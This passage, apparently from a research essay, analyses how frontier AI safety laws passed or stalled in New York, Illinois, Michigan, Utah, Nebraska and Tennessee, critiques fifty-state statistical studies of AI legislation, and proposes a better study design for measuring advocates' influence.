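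In a memo introducing the bill, Bores argued that laboratories should have a safety plan, let a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) tracks these four demands through the later drafts. The bill lost its outside audits and whistleblower protections before the legislature voted. Bores's office thought New York's labor law already provided most of the whistleblower protections.

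The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was still stricter than anything California has enacted. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and smaller "distilled" models trained to imitate them. Developers had to publish a safety protocol and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. They could not release a model they had found to carry an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

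Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to act on the bill. According to MultiState, she reportedly threatened to veto it unless she could replace its whole text with California's new law. She and Bores compromised. New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, and Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

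From 1 January 2027, developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report before deploying each new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by 90%. But Bores kept the 72-hour deadline, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules and charges the largest developers for its costs.

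### What New York took from California

California's law could have influenced the New York governor's decision on the state's bill, but not the legislature's. The legislature voted in June 2025, and Wiener did not propose his new duties for developers until July, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) recorded at the time. New York's legislators were adapting an earlier bill that had failed. Their vote is fairly good evidence that a legislature far from the AI laboratories will support demanding rules for frontier AI.

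Hochul's decision is much weaker evidence, because most of the final text comes from SB 53. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the New York law closely tracks California's in many respects. The remaining differences, such as the faster reporting and the new office, are better evidence of what New York's own advocates and legislators achieved.

California's law may have helped or hurt the New York campaign. Another Democratic governor had already signed it and companies were preparing to comply, so Hochul could approve the same rules at little political risk. But it also gave her a milder alternative to the bill the legislature had passed. California's advocates deserve some credit for New York's law if she would otherwise have vetoed RAISE, but their success weakened that law if she would otherwise have signed something closer to the June version.

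### SB 315 in Illinois

The Illinois law also followed a failed bill. In 2025 Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat, proposed a bill requiring a risk assessment every 90 days and an outside audit every year. Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025) shows that the bill went back to the House Rules Committee that April and advanced no further.

By the spring of 2026 Illinois had several competing bills. Didech and Senator Mary Edly-Allen each had a bill that combined plans for catastrophic risks with plans for protecting children from chatbots, and Anthropic supported Didech's. OpenAI had initiated SB 3444, under which a developer could have avoided liability for critical harms if it followed the EU's safety requirements or reached an agreement with a federal agency, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on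 legislation to regulate AI*). Munis (2026) described the rival bills as the latest round in a feud between the two companies.

Both companies hired lobbyists in Springfield, and after weeks of private negotiation both supported a new bill, SB 315. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, reports that Edly-Allen gave up her earlier bill because of "recommendations and red lines" from the talks. The child protection plans were among the proposals dropped. Senators announced SB 315 on 13 May and passed it 52 to 5 eight days later. The House passed it 110 to 0, according to the Daily Herald, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

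Most of SB 315's duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins (2026) finds no equivalent of the annual audit in California or New York. The auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework. Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, pointed out that a company could therefore pass the audit and still release a dangerous model (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

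| | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | California's SB 53 | RAISE from January 2027 | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Computing cost of a model above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
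| Outside audits | No | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Largest fine, first and later violations | $10 million; $30 million | $1 million; $1 million | $1 million; $3 million | $1 million; $3 million |

The opponents of SB 315 were mostly trade groups. TechNet complained that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. The American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, called audits an expensive burden on startups. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, also said the audits broke a principle that the three states would follow the same framework, according to *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026).

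Legislators began the Illinois effort, and the Secure AI Project, a national organization, helped them finish it. Its requests shaped the final amendments, as did those of Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. None of the press reports on the bill mentions an AI safety organization based in Illinois.

The audits are the best evidence that advocates made a difference in Illinois. Advocates had tried and failed to get audits in California and New York, so Illinois could not have got them by copying those states' laws. Companies also wanted the states' rules to match, which made audits harder to add. However, Edly-Allen wanted audits herself, Didech had proposed them a year earlier, and the expert group that Newsom appointed had recommended them. Two of the leading laboratories had also stopped opposing strict bills. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand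 as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) describes OpenAI's support as a sudden reversal.

### Michigan and Utah

Michigan's HB 4668 resembled the RAISE Act and also required outside audits. Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced it in June 2025. MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI* reports that experts sent by the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, another organization concerned with severe AI risks, testified for it. Lightner chaired the House Judiciary Committee, which approved the bill in September, so the approval is weak evidence of how other legislators felt.

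The bill then went to a second committee and stalled. LegiPlex's *Michigan House Bill HB4668* (2025), which runs to June 2026, lists no action after 18 September 2025. Nobody voted the bill down, so the cause is hard to identify. Republicans controlled the Michigan House and Democrats the Senate, and Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) had predicted trouble despite support from both parties. The Mackinac Center (2025), a free-market think tank, argued that the bill would drive AI development out of the state. Michigan has few AI developers to lose, so this argument should have been less persuasive there than in California.

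Utah's HB 286 is a much clearer case. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed in January 2026 that frontier developers publish safety and child protection plans and that the state protect employees who report concerns. A House committee approved the bill unanimously. On 12 February the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which argued in one sentence that the bill was "unfixable" and went against the administration's AI agenda. Days later the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

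The memo is the most likely cause because neither the advocates nor the bill changed in the few days between the committee's vote and the House's retreat. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns about states making rules on national security. Cabrera (2026) reports in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* that Republican leaders in Utah already objected to laws on how companies develop technology, so some may have welcomed a reason to stop. The House meanwhile passed another of Fiefia's bills, on companion chatbots.

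Advocates had worked hard in Utah. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), a critical article based on public records, reports that Encode and the Secure AI Project registered lobbyists there in the months before the bill appeared. Encode gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 in January, days before he introduced the bill, and later paid for a poll and mass text messages. The groups may have brought Fiefia the idea for the bill, or they may equally have chosen him because he already agreed with them. The Secure AI Project says much of the interest comes from elected officials who approach it.

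The same two groups hired lobbyists in Nebraska and Tennessee, where Republican legislators introduced bills modeled on the California and New York laws. White House officials contacted legislators in both states, and the sponsors narrowed their bills to cover only chatbots. Tennessee Senator Ken Yager told a committee on 7 April that a phone call that morning had led to his amendment. He said his bill no longer regulated companies "simply because they are a frontier developer", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) shows that the Tennessee House passed its version nine days later.

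| State and bill | Party in control | National AI safety groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Democratic | Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored it | Law in 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Democratic | Encode and the Secure AI Project supported it | Law, after the governor weakened it |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Democratic | The Secure AI Project helped shape it | Law in 2026 |
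| Michigan, HB 4668 | Divided | The Secure AI Project testified for it | No action after September 2025 |
| Utah, HB 286 | Republican | Encode and the Secure AI Project lobbied for it | No final vote |
| Nebraska, LB 1083 | Republican | Encode and the Secure AI Project lobbied for it | Cut to chatbots |
| Tennessee, SB 2171 | Republican | Encode and the Secure AI Project lobbied for it | Cut to chatbots |

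National advocates worked for all seven bills, so their presence cannot explain why only three became frontier AI laws. Those three were the only bills in states controlled by Democrats. If three of the seven bills had been picked at random to become law, the chance of picking those three would have been 1 in 35.

That figure overstates the case for party control, because New York and Illinois copied much of California's law. As with Kitschelt's four countries, there are also so few cases that some factor will nearly always fit them. Washington and Massachusetts are Democratic too, but have no known frontier AI law. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports that fifty Republican legislators wrote to President Trump in March 2026 to complain about officials who pressed states to abandon bills on risks at the leading laboratories. Party seems to have affected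 how much a state's leaders had to fear from the White House, more than whether legislators liked the idea of such laws.

### One campaign in many capitals

The national groups' activity makes it hard to score any single state's organized AI safety presence. Encode and the Secure AI Project operate from Washington and San Francisco, so a count by headquarters would miss both groups in all four states where bills stalled. Yet they spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska alone between January and mid-March 2026. The Secure AI Project's staff also testified in Michigan and Illinois and briefed an advisory council in Tennessee.

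Legislators also share text. Edly-Allen's earlier Illinois bill and the Tennessee bill were both called the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act, and both set revenue thresholds of $500 million for frontier developers and $25 million for chatbot providers. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* counts Nebraska and Utah among the states that also combined public safety with child protection. The four sponsors are very unlikely to have combined them independently, so their bills are closer to one proposal that advocates tried in four states than to four local responses to AI.

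Groups other than advocates of regulation also supply draft bills. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, finished a model AI act in 2024 that lets companies apply for relief from state rules, and the Cato Institute sees the act's influence in several state efforts. A researcher who finds similar wording in two states' bills therefore still has to find out who spread the text.

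Companies gave states a further reason to copy one another's laws. Once a developer has written a safety framework for California, it can publish the same one for New York with little extra work, but a different set of rules would require more. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws can form a national standard in the absence of a federal one. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told Illinois senators in April that their state, California and New York could create "a de facto national direction of travel". According to Dougherty, legislators estimate that the three states have about 40% of the American AI market.

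New York and Illinois therefore faced less resistance than California. If California's advocates made that state's law possible, they deserve part of the credit for the New York and Illinois laws, even where local legislators did the work. Some of that credit belongs to companies, though, if they would have accepted matching rules anyway. Political scientists have tests for whether states copied a law or adopted it for local reasons, but three adoptions are too few to use them.

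Advocates may campaign in one state to influence a decision made elsewhere. In 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts and, together with Encode and other groups, gathered thousands of petitions there. The campaign opposed a bill in Congress, by Representatives Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and Jay Obernolte, that would override state AI laws. A researcher who counted this campaign as part of advocates' presence in Massachusetts and then looked for its effect on the state's own laws would be studying the state legislature when the target was Congress.

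### Pressure from Washington

Federal attempts to override state AI laws covered every state. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and a later attempt to attach a similar one to a defense bill also failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

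The order also threatened states' federal funding. In Missouri, opponents of an AI liability bill warned that the state could lose $900 million in broadband funding, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. The order exempted child safety, which helps explain why sponsors in Nebraska and Tennessee kept the chatbot provisions of their bills and dropped the rest.

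The executive order was a shock common to all the states, but it did not affect them equally. Republican leaders in Utah or Tennessee need the president's goodwill, while a Democratic governor may gain from defying him. At the signing in Illinois, Pritzker said that many people in Congress and the administration were "captive to special interests". The order could have lowered the chance of a law in one state and raised it in another. Difference-in-differences would not remove this uneven effect.

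Federal pressure cannot fully explain which bills failed. Michigan's bill stopped moving three months before the order, though the order may have discouraged anyone from reviving it. By September 2026 the Justice Department still had not brought the lawsuits the order called for, and legislators had come to see the order as ineffective, according to a Politico report summarized in PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* (2026).

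### Industry money and the cost of provoking it

The technology industry's election spending can also affect bills in more than one state. Leading the Future is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have backed it with more than $100 million. Newsio's *Here’s what’s in the RAISE Act* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the super PAC announced it would target Bores, who was running for Congress, over his support for the RAISE Act. An announcement like that can also deter legislators in other states from backing frontier AI bills, because they may not want to face a well-funded opponent.

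If advocates provoked some of this opposition, its consequences are part of what they caused. Suppose that a campaign raises the chance of a frontier AI law in New York from 10% to 30%. In response, companies found a super PAC, and fear of it lowers the chance in ten other states from 10% to 7% each. The campaign has added 0.2 expected laws in New York and removed 0.3 elsewhere, for a net loss of 0.1:

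0.20 − (10 × 0.03) = −0.10.

A researcher who compared New York with the other states would see a gap of 23 percentage points in the advocates' favor, but would wrongly count the damage to the other states as further evidence of the advocates' success in New York.

How much of the opposition can be attributed to the advocates depends on what the companies would have done anyway. Investors in AI had reasons to resist any regulation, and states were also considering rules on chatbots, data privacy and data centers. Axios notes that Trump's executive order named only one AI law, Colorado's, which concerns discrimination by automated systems. Frontier safety advocates therefore cannot be responsible for all of the industry's spending or all of the federal pressure. But the super PAC tied its targeting of Bores directly to his bill.

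Advocates can also provoke opposition that requires less spending. The Washington Examiner emphasized that Encode had taken money from liberal donors and that the Secure AI Project's leader had worked for a foundation funded by a major Democratic donor. In a Republican state, such ties can make a bill more controversial than it would have been with only local supporters. The same lobbyists might therefore have helped get a bill introduced and also made it easier to attack. However, the White House memo on Utah did not mention the groups, so there is no direct evidence that their ties caused that bill to fail.

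Industry opposition can also backfire. Fiefia ran for Utah's state Senate in 2026 and defeated an incumbent supported by Leading the Future. PYMNTS reports that legislators increasingly see fighting the industry as an electoral advantage, and that advocacy groups, some with support linked to Anthropic, can now afford a lasting presence in state capitals. If the industry's campaign made voters more suspicious of AI companies, that gain is also part of the advocates' net effect, to the extent that they provoked the campaign.

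Fiefia plans to reintroduce his proposal. The sponsor and the Republican state would be the same, but the federal threat and the super PAC both look weaker than they did in February 2026. If the new bill passed, pressure on Utah's leaders would explain the first bill's failure better than a lack of advocates would.

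## Statistical studies of all fifty states

National AI safety groups worked on all seven of the state bills from California's SB 53 to Tennessee's SB 2171, so those bills cannot show what happens without such advocates. Lijphart advised taking ideas from a few cases and testing them statistically on as many as possible, and several teams have now compared AI legislation across all fifty states. Their results help account for confounders such as party control and income, but they help much less in judging the influence of AI safety advocates, because no team is known to have measured their activity.

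### The first AI laws, 2018 to 2022

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) uses a database kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures, an association of state lawmakers. The database listed 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states enacted 27. The researchers used an event-history model to explain both whether and when states adopted AI laws.

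The model has one row for each state in each year, starting in 2017. The outcome is 0 in each year that a state has no AI law and 1 in the year it adopts its first. The state's later years are left out, so a state that adopted its first AI law in 2020 has three 0s and one 1. A logistic regression estimates how the odds of adoption change with each of fifteen predictors when the other fourteen stay the same. The main version has 266 rows. A second version, with 305 rows, keeps states in the data after their first law so that later laws count too.

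The estimates below are for a state's first AI law. The ranges follow from the coefficients and standard errors that Parinandi and colleagues published.

| Difference between states or years | Odds of a first AI law multiplied by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment one percentage point higher | 0.35 | 0.13 to 0.96 |
| National inflation one percentage point higher | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.27 |
| One percentage point more of the national economy | 1.35 | 0.99 to 1.85 |
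| Democrats hold the governorship and both chambers | 8.9 | 0.8 to 100 |
| A bordering state already had an AI law | 2.4 | 0.4 to 15 |

An extra percentage point of unemployment would cut a state's chance of adopting in a given year from 20% to about 8%. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators avoided AI policy in hard times because voters might associate it with lost jobs. But unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short, so states may simply have passed fewer laws. The researchers' separate analysis of individual legislators' votes also fits their explanation poorly, because in some of its models legislators were more likely to vote for AI bills when unemployment and inflation were high.

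The inflation figure is national, so it cannot explain why, in a given year, one state adopted a law and another did not. It also takes at most six values, one for each year, and its effect has to be estimated separately from a general upward trend that multiplies the odds by about 19 every year. The two estimated effects may be so large and opposite in direction only because there were too few years to tell them apart.

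The estimate for unified Democratic control is large but very uncertain, and it is significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. Its range runs from a slight reduction in the odds to a hundredfold increase. This is partly because the model has fifteen predictors and at most 27 adoptions to explain, while a common rule of thumb is about ten events per predictor. The model also measures partisanship in four overlapping ways: unified control, the governor's party, the legislature's average ideology and Donald Trump's share of the vote. The association with unified control disappeared when Parinandi and colleagues looked at whether states proposed AI bills at all. A weak association reappeared in the article's supplement, which scores how far bills advanced.

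Party mattered more clearly on bills to protect consumers, for instance from discrimination by an algorithm. The estimated chance that a legislator voted yes on these bills was 99.8% for Democrats and 84% for Republicans. The researchers found no clear party difference on other AI bills, many of which promoted the industry. Votes on AI became more partisan over the period. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, likewise describe early AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan. An estimate of party's effect from those years may therefore be too low for 2026.

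Parinandi and colleagues found no significant effect of a neighbor's law, but this is poor evidence that states don't copy each other, because the range includes a fifteenfold increase in the odds. Sharing a border is also the wrong measure for frontier AI laws, since California, New York and Illinois do not border one another. A second measure, based on states with similar politics, also showed no significant effect. In an interview for the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi said that the result did not rule out the spread of policy between states.

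He also called the study "already dated". Its database was last updated in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT and a year and a half before SB 1047. The 27 laws included a plan for displaced workers in Delaware and a research partnership between universities and companies in Utah. None was a frontier AI law, and Parinandi told the podcast that legislators were treating AI as a fairly normal policy problem rather than a massive risk. The study is best read as a history of state AI policy before legislators took up severe risks.

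### Combinations of party, income and age

*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), an article for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, uses more recent bills and a different method. It covers 385 bills, with at least one from every state. The researchers write in the introduction that the bills were introduced between January 2023 and October 2025, but in the methods section they describe bills from the 2025 session. The 2025 session is more likely, because they describe the same project that way in a later article.

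Denford and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis, which identifies the combinations of conditions that go with an outcome, whereas regression estimates how much each factor adds on average. The researcher first scores how fully each state belongs to categories such as "wealthy" or "Democratic-leaning", then groups states by their combination of conditions and keeps the combinations whose members usually have the outcome. Finally, the researcher drops any condition that makes no difference to the outcome, such as age if wealthy states with Democratic governors are active whether their people are young or old.

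A Democratic-leaning electorate combined with a young population was associated with many AI bills, as was high income combined with a Democratic governor. A Republican-leaning electorate on its own was associated with few bills, as was an old population combined with either low income or a Republican governor. The method allows different combinations of conditions to produce the same result, so it avoids the assumption of a single cause that troubled Mill.

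Denford and colleagues assess the combinations by their coverage, roughly the share of active states that a combination accounts for. A combination can have high coverage and still be a poor predictor. Suppose 10 of 15 active states are wealthy, a coverage of 67%. If there are 20 wealthy states in all, a wealthy state is as likely to be inactive as active. The number of possible combinations also doubles with each yes-or-no condition added. Five conditions give 32 combinations, so with only fifty states, many combinations will contain one state or none.

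The researchers left out some likely explanations, including how much time and staff a legislature has. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, counted AI bills in 43 states and ranked the legislatures by their pay, staff and length of session. Democrats controlled six of the ten best-resourced legislatures and Republicans two. Democratic states may introduce more AI bills because their legislators have more time and help to write them. There are exceptions in both directions. Texas, for example, ranked 24th for resources but seventh for AI bills, even though a Republican-leaning electorate is supposed to be enough for low activity.

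California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington belong to both high-activity combinations. Three of these six states have passed a frontier AI law, and the other three are not known to have done so. Party, income and age may explain why a state is active on AI, but they cannot explain why Illinois passed a frontier AI law and New Jersey did not. Advocates, the size of the state or an interested legislator could be part of that explanation.

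### Which bills become law

Two months later, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* what had happened to the bills, of which they now counted 386. Bills on how governments organize and oversee AI had the highest passage rate, with 44 of 114 (38.6%) passed by 20 October 2025. The rate was 15.5% for bills on transparency and lowest for bills to protect individuals. Advocates could therefore raise their success rate by asking for bills that create committees, but those committees may achieve very little.

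Because so few bills had passed, the researchers looked mainly for conditions associated with bills not passing. They found four: a weak business environment; a workforce with little technical education; high income together with a Democratic-leaning electorate; and a Democratic governor in a Republican-leaning state. They speculate that in wealthy Democratic states a powerful technology industry persuades legislators to stall bills. However, they did not measure lobbying, and the pattern may instead arise because "not passed" includes bills that were still active. States with two-year sessions, such as California and New York, can carry a bill over into the next year.

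The cutoff date matters especially for frontier AI laws, because only California had one on 20 October 2025. Frontier AI laws have passed in wealthy states with Democratic-leaning electorates, the same combination that the analysis associated with failure. Both can be true because a state can reject most of its AI bills and still pass the one that advocates care about. Denford and colleagues plan to repeat the analysis with the 2026 sessions.

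A 2026 conference paper used logistic regression to predict which of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2024 passed. A large coalition behind the bill and alignment between its sponsor and the state's executive both strongly raised the chance of passage, while the sponsor's party made little difference. So a Republican's bill may do as well under a Republican governor as a Democrat's bill does under a Democratic governor.

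Frontier AI bills only partly fit the finding on shared party. The sponsors of the three that became law all belonged to the governor's party, and Lightner, whose bill stalled in Michigan, did not. But Newsom vetoed Wiener's SB 1047 although both were Democrats, and a bill by Fiefia, a Republican, failed in a state with a Republican governor. Whether the sponsor and governor agree on the particular bill probably matters more than whether they share a party. The finding on coalitions is also hard to interpret, since a popular bill attracts supporters who expect it to pass. And if advocates recruited the coalition, holding its size constant would hide some of their influence.

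Khan, Akengin and colleagues, in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, split the process into two stages. They analyzed 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026 with a hurdle model, which estimates separately whether a bill reaches a floor vote and, if it does, whether it becomes law:

chance of becoming law = chance of a floor vote × chance of enactment after a floor vote.

Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, and agreement between the parties was decisive for enactment. Advocates could be effective at one stage and not at the other. Suppose they raise a bill's chance of a floor vote from 20% to 40%, but AI safety's reputation as a liberal cause lowers its chance of enactment once it gets there from 50% to 30%. The overall chance of enactment rises only from 10% to 12%. A researcher who looked only at final results would see almost no effect, because the two large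 effects nearly cancel out.

### What a count of AI bills contains

These researchers all study AI legislation in general, but their counts of it differ widely. For 2025, Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* covers 210 bills, while Consumer Federation of America (2025), using a Vanderbilt University database, counts 1,065.

| Source of the count | AI bills in 2025 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
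| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | Not found |
| Denford and colleagues | 386 | Not found |
| Consumer Federation of America | 1,065 | 219 |
| MultiState | 1,136 | 136 |

MultiState found more bills than Vanderbilt but far fewer laws. Such differences arise mainly because the trackers define an AI bill differently. For example, only some lists count a budget that gives a university money for AI research. If states differ in how often they pass such budgets, a state's rank, and any correlation based on it, will depend on which tracker the researcher chose.

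A bigger problem for judging the influence of AI safety advocates is that AI bills differ in purpose. In *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, Langehennig and Roney (2026) searched about 1.45 million state bills, identified 3,124 on AI, and sorted those by purpose using a language model whose work people checked. About 62% would regulate something, but one in four was purely procedural and would set up a task force or request a report.

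Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025. Only 33 of them, from 12 states, contained rules specifically for developers or users of AI systems. By contrast, 38 states passed a total of 82 laws on deepfakes, and 28 states put AI spending into 43 budget laws. Only SB 53 and the RAISE Act, less than 1% of the total, were frontier AI laws.

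The number of AI laws a state passes is therefore a poor measure of its frontier AI legislation. If advocates won a frontier AI law in a state that would otherwise have passed nine AI laws, the total would rise to ten, just as it would with another deepfake law. An analysis of the totals could miss the advocates' influence. It could also find influence where there was none, if advocates live in large states that pass many laws on all subjects.

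### The missing measure

None of the fifteen predictors in the event-history model measures the presence of organized AI safety groups. The Brookings articles don't include it either, and the reported results on coalitions and committees concern legislators rather than outside groups. Denford and colleagues come closest to addressing it when they suggest that a state with few technical workers has fewer groups to press its legislature. If they are right, their measure of education partly reflects the presence of advocates, but it also reflects the presence of technology companies, which may want the opposite of what the advocates want.

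Parinandi told the Niskanen Center that consumer advocacy groups were the main force behind states' consumer protections, and that large companies were the main force behind other AI laws. He may well be right, but his article has no variable for either group. Even a variable for consumer advocates would not measure the influence of people who worry about severe risks, because the two groups are mostly different people.

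Government committees on AI are easier to count than advocates. *Regulating AI* (2026) reports that 31 states had set one up and that 18 of those had published committee reports. It also cites research finding that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. A committee may give advocates a place to be heard, as Newsom's expert group did in California. But a legislature that already intends to act is also more likely to appoint a committee, so the correlation is probably another case of reverse causation.

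Leaving advocates out can distort the estimates for everything else. Suppose Democratic control raises a state's chance of a frontier AI law by 10 percentage points, and a strong presence of advocates raises it by another 10. Suppose also that advocates have a strong presence in 80% of Democratic-controlled states and 20% of the others. A study that compared states only by party would find a gap of

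10 + 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 16 points,

and would credit the party with 6 points that belong to the advocates. A study that measured advocates and ignored party would make the same mistake in the other direction.

### Three laws in fifty states

Even with a measure of presence, a researcher would have only three adoptions to explain: California, New York and Illinois. An invented coding shows how little this might prove. Suppose a researcher decides that five states have a high organized AI safety presence, and all three laws come from those five. There are 19,600 ways to choose three states from fifty, and ten of them use only the five. If the laws had fallen on states at random, the probability of this result would be

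10 / 19,600 ≈ 0.05%.

That looks like overwhelming evidence for the advocates. But all three laws passed under unified Democratic control, which in 2025 existed in only fifteen states. If the five high-presence states are among the fifteen, the fairer question is how often three laws placed at random within that group would all land on the five. There are 455 ways to choose three states from fifteen, so the probability is

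10 / 455 ≈ 2.2%.

Allowing for party control has made the coincidence more than forty times as likely. It would still count as significant by the usual 5% standard, but that depends on how the researcher coded each state. No AI safety organization based in Illinois is known to have worked on SB 315, so a different researcher could reasonably code Illinois as low. That leaves four high-presence states, which passed two of the three laws. The chance of at least two laws falling in those four is

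(6 × 11 + 4) / 455 = 70 / 455 ≈ 15%,

where 6 × 11 counts the ways to pick two high-presence states and one other, and 4 counts the ways to pick three high-presence states. One debatable judgment about one state has turned a significant result into an unremarkable one.

Copying also weakens the evidence. If Illinois stays in the high group but New York's law counts as a copy of California's, two independent decisions remain. There are 105 ways to choose two states from fifteen, and ten of those pairs fall within the high group of five, so the chance that two states picked at random would both be in that group is 10 / 105, or 9.5%.

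Economic size fits the three laws even better than the invented coding does. California, New York and Illinois have the three largest economies among the fifteen states, and three laws placed at random among the fifteen would fall on exactly those states once in 455 times, or 0.2% of the time. The event-history model also gives some support for an effect of economic size, which is plausible because a company is less likely to abandon a large market. Bill counts also fit the laws well. The Consumer Federation of America lists New York, Illinois, Texas, California and Maryland as the five states with the most AI bills in 2025. All three adopters are on that list, which would happen by chance 0.05% of the time across fifty states, the same figure as for the invented coding of advocates.

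These probabilities are meaningful only if the researcher chose the groups without knowing which states had passed laws.

### Designing a better study

A better study would score the presence of organized AI safety advocates before the policy outcome and separately from it, as Htun and Weldon did for feminist movements. For each state and year since 2023, coders would record the advocates' lobbying registrations, spending and staff time as of 1 January. They would assign work to the state where it took place, so Encode's lobbyists in Utah would count toward Utah's score. They would score local organizations and visiting national ones separately, because a national group can choose a state where it already expects to win.

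The study should include every frontier AI bill, including those that failed, and every state where nobody introduced one. It should also record how far each bill got and how its duties changed along the way. Michigan's bill would then count as a success in one committee, and the amendments to the RAISE Act as a partial defeat. A simple version of the model might be:

log odds of a frontier AI law = year effect + *b* × advocates' presence in the state a year earlier + *c* × advocates' presence in the states whose text it borrowed + effects of party, economic size, laboratories and session length.

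The year effect absorbs anything that reached every state equally, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Pressure from the White House would need a separate term for each party, since it frightened Republican leaders more than Democratic ones. The coefficient *b* measures the influence of advocates in the state, and *c* measures spillover from other states. Without *c*, a law that Illinois had borrowed from California would look like evidence that a state does not need advocates to pass one.

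*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026), by the ACLU, a civil liberties organization, describes software that traces borrowed text by comparing large numbers of bills with model bills written by outside groups. The ACLU used it to find that the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress, closely resembled a model bill from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. A researcher could similarly compare every later frontier AI bill with SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though this would not show who had brought the text to the new state.

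Even with a better design, fifty states are too few to reliably detect a large effect. Suppose again that a strong advocate presence triples the chance of a frontier AI law, from 10% to 30%. A study would need about 62 independent places with advocates and 62 without to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than twice the number of states, and the states are not independent. Yearly records help establish the order of events, but they don't solve this problem, because California's results in 2025 and 2026 are not independent of each other.

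Studying earlier stages of a bill's progress would supply more data, because far more states have considered a frontier AI bill in committee than have enacted one. National groups could also list the states where they would be willing to campaign and choose among them at random, so that the choice would not depend on how receptive each state's government was. Even a small trial could show whether advocates get bills introduced or heard, though not whether they get them enacted.

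As early as the 2027 legislative sessions, coders could score the advocates' presence in states such as Texas and Utah before anyone knows what the legislatures will do.
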